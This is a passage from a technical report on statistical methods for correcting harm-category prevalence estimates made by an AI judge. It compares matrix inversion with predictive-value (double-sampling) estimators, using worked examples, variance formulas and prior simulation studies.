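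The correction adds uncertainty, which can outweigh the bias it removes. Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman tested the method on six datasets. They split each one at random 100 times, with different mixes of categories in the labelled and unlabelled parts. The corrected counts were right on average, but in the smaller datasets they varied so much that a single corrected count could be further from the truth than the raw count.

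Lee and colleagues found the same when they ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the data used for calibration, the raw results matched the human ranking exactly in 86% of random splits, and the corrected results in only 46%. With 40% used for calibration, the corrected results matched it in 75% of splits and the raw results in 61%.

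### Matrices that are singular or nearly so

A matrix without an inverse is called singular. M is singular if two of its columns are identical, meaning that the judge gives the same mix of verdicts for two true categories. If the columns for harassment and hate were identical, any split of the two categories' combined share would fit the raw shares equally well, so the equations would determine only the total. M is also singular if one column is a weighted average of others. This would happen, for example, if the judge labeled half the outputs in a third category the way it labels harassment and the other half the way it labels hate.

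An estimated matrix is rarely exactly singular, but it can be close enough that small errors in the data become large errors in the result. Suppose the judge labelled 50% of harassment correctly and 35% of it as hate, and labelled 45% of hate correctly and 45% of it as harassment. The inverse still exists, but its hate row now multiplies hate verdicts by 7.4 and harassment verdicts by −5.2. If the true share of hate is 3%, the standard error of its estimate rises from 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points with the same validation sample. The calculation gives no warning of this, so the standard errors are the best way to notice the problem.

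Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman give a simple condition that rules out exact singularity. They divide each column by its count of correct verdicts and show that the resulting matrix has an inverse if the errors in every column add up to less than one. To meet this condition, the judge must label more than half of each true category correctly. They leave open whether the condition also covers M, but it does, because dividing a column by a nonzero number doesn't change whether a matrix is singular. The judge in the running example meets the condition, since its lowest rate of correct labels is 60%. A judge that fails the condition may still have an invertible matrix.

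Bunse reports in *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count* that version 0.1.6 of the quantification package QuaPy returned the raw shares when the matrix was singular, so a user could mistake uncorrected figures for corrected ones. The alternative is the pseudo-inverse, which always exists and equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. If several solutions fit equally well, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. For two categories with identical columns, it splits their total in half. Bunse notes that there is no practical reason to prefer that solution.

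### Negative shares

Estimates from p = M⁻¹q can fall below zero because the inverse contains negative entries. The corrected share of hate is negative whenever there are fewer hate verdicts than the judge's errors alone should produce under the estimated M.

The corrected share of a rare category can easily be negative. Suppose hate falls to 0.5% of outputs and benign outputs rise to 92.5%, so that the raw shares are 90.00, 5.00, 2.48 and 2.53%. In the validation sample, the judge by chance labels 6 of the 400 benign outputs as hate instead of the expected 4. The estimated rate for this error is then 1.5% instead of 1%, which moves the corrected share of hate from 0.5% to −0.5%.

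A negative share can also be a sign that the invariance assumption has failed. If the share is several standard errors below zero, chance is unlikely to explain it, and the validation sample probably does not represent the outputs.

The simplest repair is to set negative estimates to zero and divide the rest by their new total. Constrained least squares instead looks for the closest fit to the raw shares among valid lists only, which have no negative entries and sum to one. Firat (2016), in *Unified Framework for Quantification*, shows how to write this as a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve for any number of categories. The two repairs give different results in the example:

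| Category | True share | Plain inversion | Clipped and rescaled | Constrained least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 92.5 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| Harassment | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Hate | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Rescaling takes the missing half point from all categories in proportion to their size, so almost all of it comes from benign outputs. Constrained least squares takes about nine tenths of it from harassment. This is more sensible, because when the estimate of hate is too low, the estimate of harassment is usually too high.

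The third option, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates M and p together. It chooses the values that make the validation table and the raw counts most probable, by maximising

Σ_a Σ_b n(a, b) log M(a, b) + Σ_a N(a) log [Σ_b M(a, b) p(b)]

where n(a, b) is a count in the validation table and N(a) is the number of judged outputs with verdict a. If plain inversion gives no negative shares, the result is the same as that of inversion. Otherwise the method can revise the error rates as well as the prevalences. In the example, it sets hate to zero and lowers the estimated rate of false hate verdicts on benign outputs a little below 1.5%, since that rate rests on only six cases. Least squares would treat the 1.5% as exact.

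*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-category version of the inversion method to AI judges. Its formula also includes the prevalence in the terms for the validation sample, which assumes the sample has the same mix of categories as the outputs to be measured. This makes the estimate more precise for a random sample, but it loses the main advantage of the inversion method and would be wrong for the 650 outputs above. Shen and colleagues also restrict the judge's error rates to intervals calculated from the labelled data. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the outputs into groups.

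All three repairs bias small shares upwards. Plain inversion is nearly right on average because estimates that are too low balance those that are too high, but the repairs remove only the low ones. With a standard error of 1.35 points and normally distributed errors, a category that is entirely absent would average 0.54% after clipping, and rescaling would then lower this very slightly. A true share of 0.5% would average 0.8%. At 3% the bias almost disappears because negative estimates are rare.

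As long as hate is the only category whose estimate would turn negative, constrained least squares has the same upward bias for hate as clipping, and maximum likelihood has nearly the same bias. They differ from clipping in which categories they underestimate to compensate. On average, least squares mainly underestimates harassment, while clipping followed by rescaling mainly underestimates the benign share. The intervals of Shen and colleagues can add a further bias in either direction. For example, if the true rate of false hate verdicts lies above the permitted interval, the estimate attributes too many of these verdicts to true hate.

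When averaging monthly figures, it is therefore better to average the unconstrained estimates, including the negative ones, and apply the constraint once at the end. Twelve clipped figures for an absent category, each with its own validation sample, would still average about half a percent.

For a single published table, the constrained methods have been more accurate than plain inversion. In Bunse's comparison on a benchmark of text samples with 28 categories, the average error per category was 2.5 percentage points for raw counts, 2.2 for matrix inversion, 1.6 for constrained least squares and 1.3 for his own variant, which keeps the shares positive by writing them as exponentials divided by their sum. Correcting each category separately gave an error of 2.6 points, slightly worse than no correction. Rare categories remained difficult for every method. Even with Bunse's variant, the average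 error relative to a category's true size was 126%.

### A simulation with six categories

Lee and colleagues also tested plain inversion in their simulation of 1,000 conference papers. They estimated the six-by-six matrix from a validation sample of 200 more papers. The figures are averages over 10 repetitions, with standard errors in brackets.

| Grade | True count | Raw count | Corrected count |
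|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 (1.9) | 53.7 (3.8) |
| Reject | 150 | 127.1 (2.3) | 149.9 (6.0) |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 (3.4) | 279.9 (11.8) |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 (2.4) | 264.5 (11.8) |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 (2.1) | 195.0 (7.1) |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 (1.1) | 57.0 (3.7) |

Correction reduced the sum of the six errors from 167 papers to 50. Most of the reduction came from the "accept" and "weak accept" grades. For "strong accept", the raw average was seven papers too low and the corrected average was seven too high.

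The standard errors of the corrected counts are two to five times as large as those of the raw counts. If they are standard errors of the mean, as the term implies, single runs scatter about three times as widely, because each mean combines ten runs. The corrected count of "weak reject" grades would then typically vary by 37 papers from one run to the next. On this reading, the typical error of a single corrected count is smaller than that of the raw count for only three of the six grades. It is larger for "weak reject" and "strong accept", and slightly larger for "strong reject". A developer has only one validation sample, so the error of a single run is the one that applies.

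The simulation is also easier than a harm taxonomy because review grades have an order, and a judge that drifts towards the middle mostly confuses adjacent grades. Lee and colleagues suggest setting the rates of confusion between distant grades to zero when data are scarce. Harm categories have no such order, so there is no general rule for which entries of M should be small. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) treats ordered categories as a separate problem with its own methods.

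The mix of categories matters even more. The most common grade covers 30% of the papers and the rarest 5%, so no grade produces as many false verdicts as benign outputs do. If 90% of outputs were benign and 0.5% were hate, the errors for the rare category would be far larger relative to its size. The simulated judge also used one fixed matrix, so the experiment could not test what happens when error rates change.

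Firat tested the method on real data, some of it with unordered categories. His constrained version reduced the average error from 10.4 to 2.0 percentage points for five groups of occupations and from 3.7 to 0.4 points for ten kinds of image. For tweets on 69 topics, with only 30 labelled examples per category, it reduced the error only from 14.5 to 9.6 points. The baseline averaged the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. Firat created the test sets by varying the proportions of categories within the same data, so the results support the method for unordered categories whose prevalences change, but they do not show whether it works when the content of the categories changes too.

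## Applying predictive values instead

Matrix inversion works backwards from the verdicts to the prevalences that would have produced them. The predictive-value method is more direct. For each verdict, experts record the true categories of a sample of outputs that received it, and the method applies the resulting proportions to all outputs with that verdict.

### From verdicts to true shares

The derivation is the same as for q = Mp, except that verdict and truth change places. For any true category b,

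P(truth is b) = Σ_a P(judge says a) × P(truth is b | judge says a)

The first factor is the raw share of verdict a, and the second is an entry of the predictive-value matrix V:

p(b) = Σ_a q(a) V(b, a)

The unknown prevalence is alone on the left, so there are no simultaneous equations to solve. Every number on the right lies between 0 and 1, so no estimate can be negative. The estimates also sum to one, because the entries of V for each verdict sum to one.

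Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 outputs, and experts label 2,000 of them, drawn at random. If chance plays no tricks, they find these counts:

| Judge verdict | Truth: benign | Truth: harassment | Truth: hate | Truth: self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,728 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1,757 |
| Harassment | 36 | 60 | 18 | 0 | 114 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 36 | 0 | 79 |
| Self-harm | 18 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |

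Inversion divides each column by its total, and the predictive-value method divides each row by its total:

| Judge verdict | Truth: benign | Truth: harassment | Truth: hate | Truth: self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Harassment | 31.6% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Hate | 22.8% | 31.6% | 45.6% | 0 |
| Self-harm | 36.0% | 0 | 0 | 64.0% |

The estimated share of hate is the sum of each entry in the hate column multiplied by the raw share of its verdict. Benign verdicts contribute 0.8785 × 0.34% = 0.3%, harassment verdicts 0.0570 × 15.8% = 0.9%, and hate verdicts 0.0395 × 45.6% = 1.8%. The total is 3.0%, which matches the true share. The judge put two fifths of all hateful outputs in another category.

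### Double sampling

The statistician Aaron Tenenbein worked out the theory of this design, which he called double sampling, for two categories in 1970 and for more than two in 1972. A cheap but fallible method classifies a large sample, and an expensive, accurate one also classifies a random part of it. Tenenbein showed that the predictive-value estimate is then the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the prevalences that make the observed data most probable.

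The proof takes four steps.

1. An output with an expert label contributes the probability of its verdict and its true category together, which is q(a) × V(b, a). An output without an expert label contributes only the probability of its verdict, q(a).

2. Multiplying over all outputs and taking logarithms gives

Σ_a N(a) log q(a) + Σ_a Σ_b n(a, b) log V(b, a)

where N(a) is the number of all judged outputs with verdict a, including those that the experts labelled, and n(a, b) is a count in the validation table.

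3. The first sum contains only q and the second only V, so each can be maximised separately. The best value of q(a) is the raw share N(a)/N, where N is the number of judged outputs. The best value of V(b, a) is n(a, b)/n(a), the proportion of labelled outputs with verdict a that are truly b.

4. A maximum likelihood estimate of several quantities also gives the maximum likelihood estimate of anything calculated from them. Since p(b) is Σ_a q(a) V(b, a), inserting the two estimates gives the best estimate of p(b).

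The first step uses the same V for labelled and unlabelled outputs, which relies on the labelled outputs having been drawn at random. It would be wrong if experts had picked the outputs that looked most suspicious. Describing the data with M and p instead of q and V would not change the maximum likelihood estimate, because both descriptions have 15 free numbers and each can be calculated from the other. Plain inversion gives a different and usually less precise estimate because it ignores how common each category was in the random sample.

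### Post-stratification by verdict

Survey statisticians call this calculation post-stratification. They draw a random sample, sort it into groups whose true sizes they know from elsewhere, and weight each group to its true size. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) describes this for Norwegian labour statistics. Government registers recorded who in the whole population was in the labour force, but late updates and different definitions caused errors. A quarterly survey gave more accurate answers for a sample. Statisticians grouped the sampled people by register entry and weighted each group to its register total. An AI judge's verdicts correspond to the register entries, and the experts' classifications correspond to the survey answers.

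The expert labels in a random sample already give an unbiased estimate of every share without the judge's verdicts. The weights only correct for chance differences between the mix of verdicts in the sample and the mix in all outputs. Suppose the judge had given the verdict "hate" to 90 of the 2,000 labelled outputs instead of 79, and "benign" to 11 fewer, and that 41 of the 90 were truly hate. The experts would then find about 65 cases of hate in the whole sample, or 3.25%. But only 3.95% of all 10,000 outputs have the verdict "hate", so each of the 90 outputs gets a weight of 79/90, and the estimate returns to 3.0%.

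The weights cannot remove chance differences within a verdict. If 45 of 79 hate verdicts had happened to be correct instead of 36, the estimate would be too high by 0.45 percentage points.

### The variance

The estimate contains two kinds of random error, one from V and one from q. For verdict a, the proportion of true hate comes from n(a) labelled outputs and has variance V(1 − V)/n(a). Different verdicts involve different outputs, so their errors are independent. In a random sample n(a) is close to n × q(a), where n is the total number of expert labels, and the variance of the estimate for category b becomes

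Var(p̂(b)) ≈ (1/n) Σ_a q(a) V(b, a)[1 − V(b, a)] + (1/N) [Σ_a q(a) V(b, a)² − p(b)²]

Tenenbein found a form that is easier to interpret, which Swensen also uses:

Var(p̂) ≈ p(1 − p) × [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

K is the reliability coefficient. With two categories, it is the squared correlation between the verdict and the truth, so it is 0 when the verdicts contain no information and 1 when they are always right. With more categories, the formula also holds for each category b if K is the share of the variation in "belongs to b or not" that the verdicts explain. The variance equals that of n expert labels alone when K is 0, and that of N expert labels when K is 1, as if the experts had read everything.

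| Category | K | Standard error, experts and judge (points) | Standard error, experts alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Harassment | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Hate | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The gain is modest. For hate, the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 630 more expert labels on top of the 2,000. Even an unlimited number would be worth only about 860, because the error in V depends only on the number of expert labels.

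About half of the error from V in the hate estimate comes from the 79 outputs with the verdict "hate", and more than a third comes from the 114 with the verdict "harassment". The remaining 15% comes from the benign verdicts, where six missed cases among 1,757 outputs represent a tenth of all hate. Changing the number of outputs labeled for each verdict can shift these shares.

### A second model with more hate

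A random sample of the judged outputs gives the right V for those outputs. Applying V to any other set assumes that P(truth | verdict) is the same in both. By Bayes' rule, V depends on the prevalences as well as on M, so this assumption fails when the prevalences change but M stays the same, except in special cases such as a perfect judge.

For example, harm was unusually common in the 650 outputs used for inversion, so dividing each row of their table by its total suggests that 67% of hate verdicts are correct, when 46% are correct among the judged outputs. The predictive-value method would then put hate at 6.5% instead of 3%, and harassment at 7.7% instead of 5%.

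The same error occurs when developers measure a judge's predictive values on one model and apply them to the next. Suppose a second model produces 80% benign outputs, 4% harassment, 12% hate and 4% self-harm. The judge has the same M, so the raw shares follow from q = Mp. The last column shows the estimates calculated with the predictive values from the first model.

| Category | True share | Raw share | Corrected with the old predictive values |
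|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Harassment | 4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Hate | 12 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The second model produces three times as much hate as harassment. The raw shares have the two in the right order, but the corrected shares put harassment above hate. The correction also makes the benign and self-harm shares less accurate, and it barely improves the harassment share.

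The proportion of hate verdicts that are correct rises from 46% with the first model to 80% with the second, because there is more true hate and less harassment to mistake for it. The proportion of harassment verdicts that are really hate also rises, from 16% to 47%. Applying the old predictive values counts most of that hate as harassment or benign.

One can't recalculate V directly for the second model, because Bayes' rule requires that model's prevalences, which are the quantities being estimated. One can start from the old prevalences, calculate V from M, estimate new prevalences, and repeat. The first round gives 5.6% hate, the second gives 7.1%, and further rounds slowly approach 12%. But this relies on M staying the same and ends at the result that inversion gives in one step.

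The errors follow a pattern. Estimates made with old predictive values are pulled towards the prevalences in the old validation sample. With two categories the size of the pull is exact:

estimate = old prevalence + K × (new prevalence − old prevalence)

Here K is the reliability coefficient in the old sample. A one-point rise in prevalence raises the raw share by sensitivity + specificity − 1 points. A one-point rise in the raw share then raises the estimate by the difference between the shares of true cases among positive and negative verdicts. K is the product of these two numbers. The rule is only approximate in the four-category example, where true hate rises by nine points and the estimate by 2.6, or 29% of the change, while K for hate is 0.30. So when a judge improves precision only a little, the estimate also misses most of any change in prevalence.

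Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with two categories. They fixed the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied the accuracy in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. Inversion stayed unbiased throughout, while the predictive-value method was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. For their simulated judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the formula above gives an estimate of 32% when the validation accuracy is 25% and 66% when it is 75%.

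The safest remedy is to draw a new random sample from each model and estimate V again. Swensen studied the equivalent problem of measuring change between two survey dates, with accurate labels at both. In three invented examples, with K at 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77, post-stratification reduced the variance of the estimated change to 60, 49 and 23% of the variance from the survey alone. Interviewing half of the first sample again at the second date reduced it further, to 44, 34 and 21%. This further reduction was smallest where the register was most accurate.

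### Reusing predictive values at Pinterest

New labels for every comparison can cost too much, so some organisations reuse predictive values anyway. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe such a system at Pinterest, which covers about 100 experiments a day. A machine-learning model scores each item for a category. Xu and colleagues divide the scores into buckets, use a sample labelled by a language model to measure the proportion of true cases in each bucket, and multiply each proportion by the bucket's share of views. This is the predictive-value method with score buckets in place of verdicts. Its variance formula has only the term for V, because the platform counts all views and so knows each bucket's share exactly.

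The proportions come from all of Pinterest's traffic, and the system reuses them for every experiment and user group. Xu and colleagues call this an approximation. They update the proportions from a recurring labelled sample, which accounts for changes over time but not for differences between groups.

Xu and colleagues checked the system against separate language-model labels about 300 times, and its 95% interval contained the separate estimate in 92% of cases. In one experiment, stricter filtering lowered the prevalence of a category by 0.70 percentage points according to the direct labels and by 1.03 points according to the reused proportions. For a second category, the reductions were 0.31 and 0.49 points. Chance could explain either difference, but both times the reused proportions gave a reduction about 50% larger. The researchers write that all their estimates fell within the intervals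 of the direct labels, but in their table the estimate for the second category after filtering is 0.87%, below the interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

These checks support reuse within one platform, where most experiments change prevalence only a little. They do not measure agreement with human experts, because the direct labels also come from a language model. Prevalence can differ far more between two AI models than between two versions of a recommendation system, as in the example with 3% and 12% hate.

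### Conditioning on features of the output

Some researchers argue that predictive values can carry over to new populations if they depend on more than the verdict, such as the language of the output. Suppose 60% of hate verdicts on English outputs are correct, but only 20% of those on outputs in other languages. If 65% of the hate verdicts in the validation sample are on English outputs, then 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 20% = 46% of all hate verdicts in the sample are correct. If only 20% of the hate verdicts in a later set are on English outputs, the true figure falls to 28%. The overall value of 46% would then be far too high, but separate values for each language group would still give the right answer.

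Multicalibration extends this idea to many overlapping groups and to judges that return a probability instead of a verdict. Let f(x) be the probability of hate that the judge gives for output x, and let Y be 1 if the output is truly hate and 0 if not. The judge is calibrated if, among all outputs that get a probability of 30%, 30% are truly hate, and likewise for every other value. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) defines the stronger condition, which must hold within every group g on a chosen list as well:

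E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = v and X belongs to g] = 0, for every value v and every group g

In practice the condition holds only approximately, and the definition tolerates larger errors in smaller groups.

The argument for why this helps begins with the error in an estimated prevalence, which is the average of Y − f(X) over the new outputs. Let w(x) be how many times more common output x is in the new set than in the old one. If the probability of hate for a given x is the same in both sets, the error can be written as an average over the old set:

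E_new[Y − f(X)] = E_old[w(X) × (Y − f(X))]

For example, if w is constant within each language, the right side is a weighted sum of the languages' average errors. Multicalibration makes each average zero, so the estimate for the new set is unbiased. The proof does not depend on the new set, so one calibration can serve many later sets, provided the listed groups cover the ways those sets differ.

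*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) connected multicalibration, an idea from fairness research, to estimates for populations unknown during training. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a similar transfer result and cites studies in which multicalibrated predictors did at least as well as reweighting the old data for each new population, and often better.

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to counting categories and proves that multicalibration is sufficient for unbiased prevalence estimates under covariate shift. In the paper's simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while that of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced the bias in estimates of employment in different US states, based on census survey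 data, and in estimates based on a language model's classifications of political texts from four countries. Neither application involved harm categories.

The language example is a case of covariate shift, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines as a change in how common the features are while the probability of each category given the features stays fixed. Work on inversion usually assumes prior probability shift, in which only the category sizes change. Linder and colleagues criticise methods that use fixed error rates because covariate shift can change those rates, much as the move towards veiled harassment did in the earlier example.

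By contrast, the second model's outputs could have the same mix of languages, lengths and topics as before and still contain four times as much hate. Hate verdicts would then be correct more often within each group, so the old probabilities would all be too low. The proof fails because an output's frequency now depends on its true category, which isn't among the recorded features. Grouping outputs by whether they are truly hate would solve the problem, but only the experts could do that.

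*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) describes the same failure in classifiers whose scores fit the prevalence in their training data. When prevalence changed by different amounts in two demographic groups, the scores became biased by different amounts, and the gap between the groups grew for every method tested.

The full text would be a sufficient feature for an ideal judge, which could tell hate from harassment and would give probabilities close to 0 or 1. But a real judge gives the same probability to texts that experts would separate, so its errors depend on how common each kind of text is. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* therefore treats a stable relation between scores and true categories as a separate assumption, since covariate shift alone does not guarantee it.

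Linder and colleagues advise that the calibration data should cover the main features along which target populations may differ. For an AI judge, these could include language, length, topic and whether the user tried to provoke a harmful answer. Every added feature divides the expert labels into smaller groups. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that the number of labels needed for a multicalibration error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a simple average. Estimating prevalence requires a weaker condition, because the proof above needs only the average error in each group to be zero, not the error at every probability value. But 2,000 random outputs contain only about 60 cases of true hate, and splitting those by four or five features leaves very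 few in each group.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) also applies multicalibration to AI judges that choose the better of two answers, and reports that it reduced known biases and improved accuracy on five benchmarks. These tests measured single preferences, not the share of each category, so they don't show how well the method would correct a harm count after a change of model.

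## Choosing between the two methods

The matrix inversion method and the predictive-value method can use the same validation sample. Let p_v be the true category shares in that sample, according to the experts, q_v the shares of the judge's verdicts in the sample, and q the raw verdict shares among all judged outputs. Both methods start from p_v and adjust it for the gap between q_v and q, and they differ only in the size of the adjustment.

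### An identity for one validation sample

Multiplying the estimated entry M(a, b) by p_v(b) gives the share of the sample with verdict a and true category b. Adding these shares up over all true categories gives the share with verdict a, so Mp_v = q_v holds exactly in any sample. The same reasoning with verdicts and true categories exchanged gives Vq_v = p_v. Splitting q into q_v and the gap then leads to

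matrix inversion: p = p_v + M⁻¹(q − q_v)

predictive values: p = p_v + V(q − q_v)

The entries of V lie between 0 and 1, so the predictive-value method shrinks the gap. The inverse of M has entries as large as 2.1 in the running example, so inversion enlarges it.

Whether to shrink or enlarge the gap in verdict rates between the labelled sample and the outputs to be measured depends on what caused it. In a sample of 650 outputs from a collection where harm was unusually common, 15.4% were truly hate. The judge gave the verdict "hate" to 13.7% of the sample and 3.95% of the outputs to be measured, a gap of about 9.8 points. Inversion correctly enlarges this gap to 12.4 points, because the sample really did contain far more hate, and subtracting 12.4 points from 15.4% gives the true rate of 3.0%. The predictive-value method shrinks the gap to 8.9 points and gives 6.5%.

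Now suppose the sample consists of 400 outputs drawn at random from the judged ones. It should contain about 16 "hate" verdicts, but by chance it has 12, and four more "benign" verdicts than expected. The share of "hate" verdicts is therefore one percentage point lower than expected. About 46% of "hate" verdicts are correct and almost no outputs judged "benign" are hateful, so the sample probably has about 1.8 fewer truly hateful outputs than expected, or 0.45 percentage points. The predictive-value method adds exactly this amount.

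Inversion adds 2.1 points to the estimate for hate. It assumes the gap is a real difference in prevalence and calculates how much more hate would produce it, given that the judge recognises only 60% of hate. It also subtracts one point from harassment, because more hate should have raised the number of "harassment" verdicts too, but it did not.

### The cost in expert labels

The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for 400 random labels and a very large number of judged outputs. The last column is for estimates that use only the shares the experts found, without the judge.

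| Category | True share | Matrix inversion | Predictive values | Expert labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90% | 1.36 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| Harassment | 5% | 2.50 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Hate | 3% | 2.17 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 2% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

For hate, inversion would need about 3,700 labels to be as precise as predictive values are with 400, and 2,600 to be as precise as 400 expert labels without any judge. These are large-sample approximations, and the figure for inversion is rough because the sample contains only about 12 hateful outputs.

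It may seem odd that adding thousands of verdicts can make an estimate worse. The reason is easiest to see with two categories, where both methods have the form p_v + λ(q − q_v), with a single number λ as the multiplier. If C is the covariance between truth and verdict, the variance is

Var = (1/n) [p(1 − p) − 2λC + λ²q(1 − q)]

At λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge. As λ grows, the variance falls until λ = C / [q(1 − q)], the multiplier used by the predictive-value method, and then rises. At twice this multiplier, the variance returns to its value at λ = 0, and beyond that, using the judge gives a higher variance than ignoring it. Inversion uses the best multiplier divided by K, the reliability coefficient from Tenenbein's formula, so it exceeds this limit whenever K is below one half.

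| Estimate | Variance with two categories |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | p(1 − p) / n |
| Predictive values | (1 − K) × p(1 − p) / n |
| Matrix inversion | (1 − K) / K × p(1 − p) / n |

Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for inversion to beat expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4%, and at that level the condition holds only for a prevalence of 50%. With both at 95%, it holds for prevalences between 6.3% and 93.7%, which excludes a harm category that makes up 3% of outputs. Even with both at 99%, the prevalence must be at least 1%.

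Lee and colleagues also checked seven current judges on human preferences between the chatbot Alpaca-13B and its competitors. None met the condition at any win rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the judge.

With four categories, inversion must also separate harms that the judge confuses with each other, such as harassment and hate. This gives the hate estimate a standard error of 2.17 points, compared with 1.45 if the two-category formula were applied to hate against everything else. The error is larger because inversion estimates harassment and hate together, which protects the hate estimate against changes in the amount of harassment. This protection is unnecessary with a random sample of the same outputs, because the amount of harassment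 has not changed. The problem hardly affects self-harm, which the judge never confuses with the other harms.

### Tests with several categories

The most detailed comparisons with more than two categories come from remote sensing. In *Calibration of Remotely Sensed Proportion or Area Estimates for Misclassification Error*, Czaplewski and Catts (1992) started from 282 field plots in North Carolina with both ground surveys and classifications from aerial photographs. They used the error table, which covered 21 types of land, to build an artificial population with known true shares. By merging types in different ways, they made eight classification systems with 4 to 21 categories and accuracies of 56% to 95%. From each they drew tens of thousands of random validation samples and applied both methods.

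The predictive-value method was better on every criterion:

| Criterion | Matrix inversion | Predictive values |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable results, 4 categories, 50–100 plots | 25–40% | almost none |
| Unusable results, 10 categories, 500 plots | 30–80% | almost none |
| Unusable results, 21 categories, 1,000 or more plots | all | none |
| Plots needed for equal precision, in two of the systems | 2,000 | 200–400 |

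Czaplewski and Catts counted a result as unusable if the matrix had no inverse or any share was negative. The two systems in the last row had 4 and 10 categories, with about 75% and 73% of classifications correct, respectively. The ratio between five and ten to one is close to the nine-to-one ratio for hate in the running example. The methods were about equally precise only in the simplest system, which had four categories and 95% accuracy.

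The usable results from inversion were less biased than the raw shares, but they were still biased except with simple systems or very large samples. Some of this bias probably comes from the study's design. Czaplewski and Catts dropped every result with a negative share, which removes estimates of rare categories that are too low and keeps those that are too high. A user who applies constrained least squares would get a usable result from most of these samples, so the percentages in the table overstate how often inversion fails in practice. The design does not explain the differences in precision as easily.

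Walsh and Burk (1993), in *Calibration of satellite classifications of land area*, ran another large simulation for forestry, varying the mix of land cover, the accuracy of the classification and the size of the sample. The predictive-value method consistently outperformed inversion. They add that, for both methods, the reference data must be independent of the data used to train the classifier. For an AI judge, this means the validation sample should exclude outputs that developers used to tune the judge's prompt, since the judge will make fewer errors on them than on others.

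Chen and Goodchild, in *Calibrating Area Estimate Bias on Categorical Maps Using the Contingency Table*, measured how often a correction improves on the experts' own count, which neither simulation did. They used two maps of the area around Kingston, Ontario, treating one map with 10 types of land as the truth and correcting the other with 600 random points. They repeated this 100 times. Predictive values were closer to the truth than the sample alone in 70% of estimates, and inversion was closer in 56.5%. In a direct comparison, predictive values were closer than inversion in 65% of cases.

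The results varied widely by type. Inversion improved on the sample in 87% of runs for water, which the map classified very accurately, but in fewer than half of the runs for four types, including residential and industrial roofs. Inversion still did worse even though Chen and Goodchild discarded every run with a negative estimate, which favours it. But the average estimates of the two methods and the sample did not differ significantly. With 600 labels and a good classifier, the choice of method affects the spread of individual estimates more than their average.

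All three studies drew the validation sample at random from the area to be measured, so they show what happens when the gap is due to chance. They do not test the case inversion is designed for.

### Tests with two categories

For two categories, there is a proof as well as simulations. According to Meertens and colleagues, Kloos and his co-authors showed that the predictive-value method always has a smaller mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias) than inversion if the validation sample is a random sample of the target population. This agrees with the formulas above, since (1 − K) / K is larger than 1 − K for any imperfect judge. *Comparing correction methods to reduce misclassification bias*, by Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021), also includes estimators that make no correction, and concludes that the predictive-value method performs best in most applications.

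Epidemiologists have compared the methods for a different quantity, the odds ratio. In a case-control study, this is the odds of exposure (to a drug, say) among people with a disease, divided by the odds among people without it. If the exposure records contain errors, either method can correct the exposure counts in each group. In *Matrix Methods for Estimating Odds Ratios with Misclassified Exposure Data*, Morrissey and Spiegelman measured each method's efficiency relative to maximum likelihood, which makes the best use of the data. In a study of sudden infant death syndrome, the relative efficiency was 0.99 for the predictive-value method and 0.19 for inversion, so the variance with inversion was about five times as large.

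That result assumes that the two groups have different error rates, so each needs its own matrix. Under this assumption, Morrissey and Spiegelman found the predictive-value method more efficient in every case. If both groups share the same error rates, neither method is always better, because inversion can then estimate one matrix from all the validation data. Likewise, in an evaluation that compares two AI models, inversion benefits if one matrix is right for both, but Fiedler's biology results show that this cannot be assumed.

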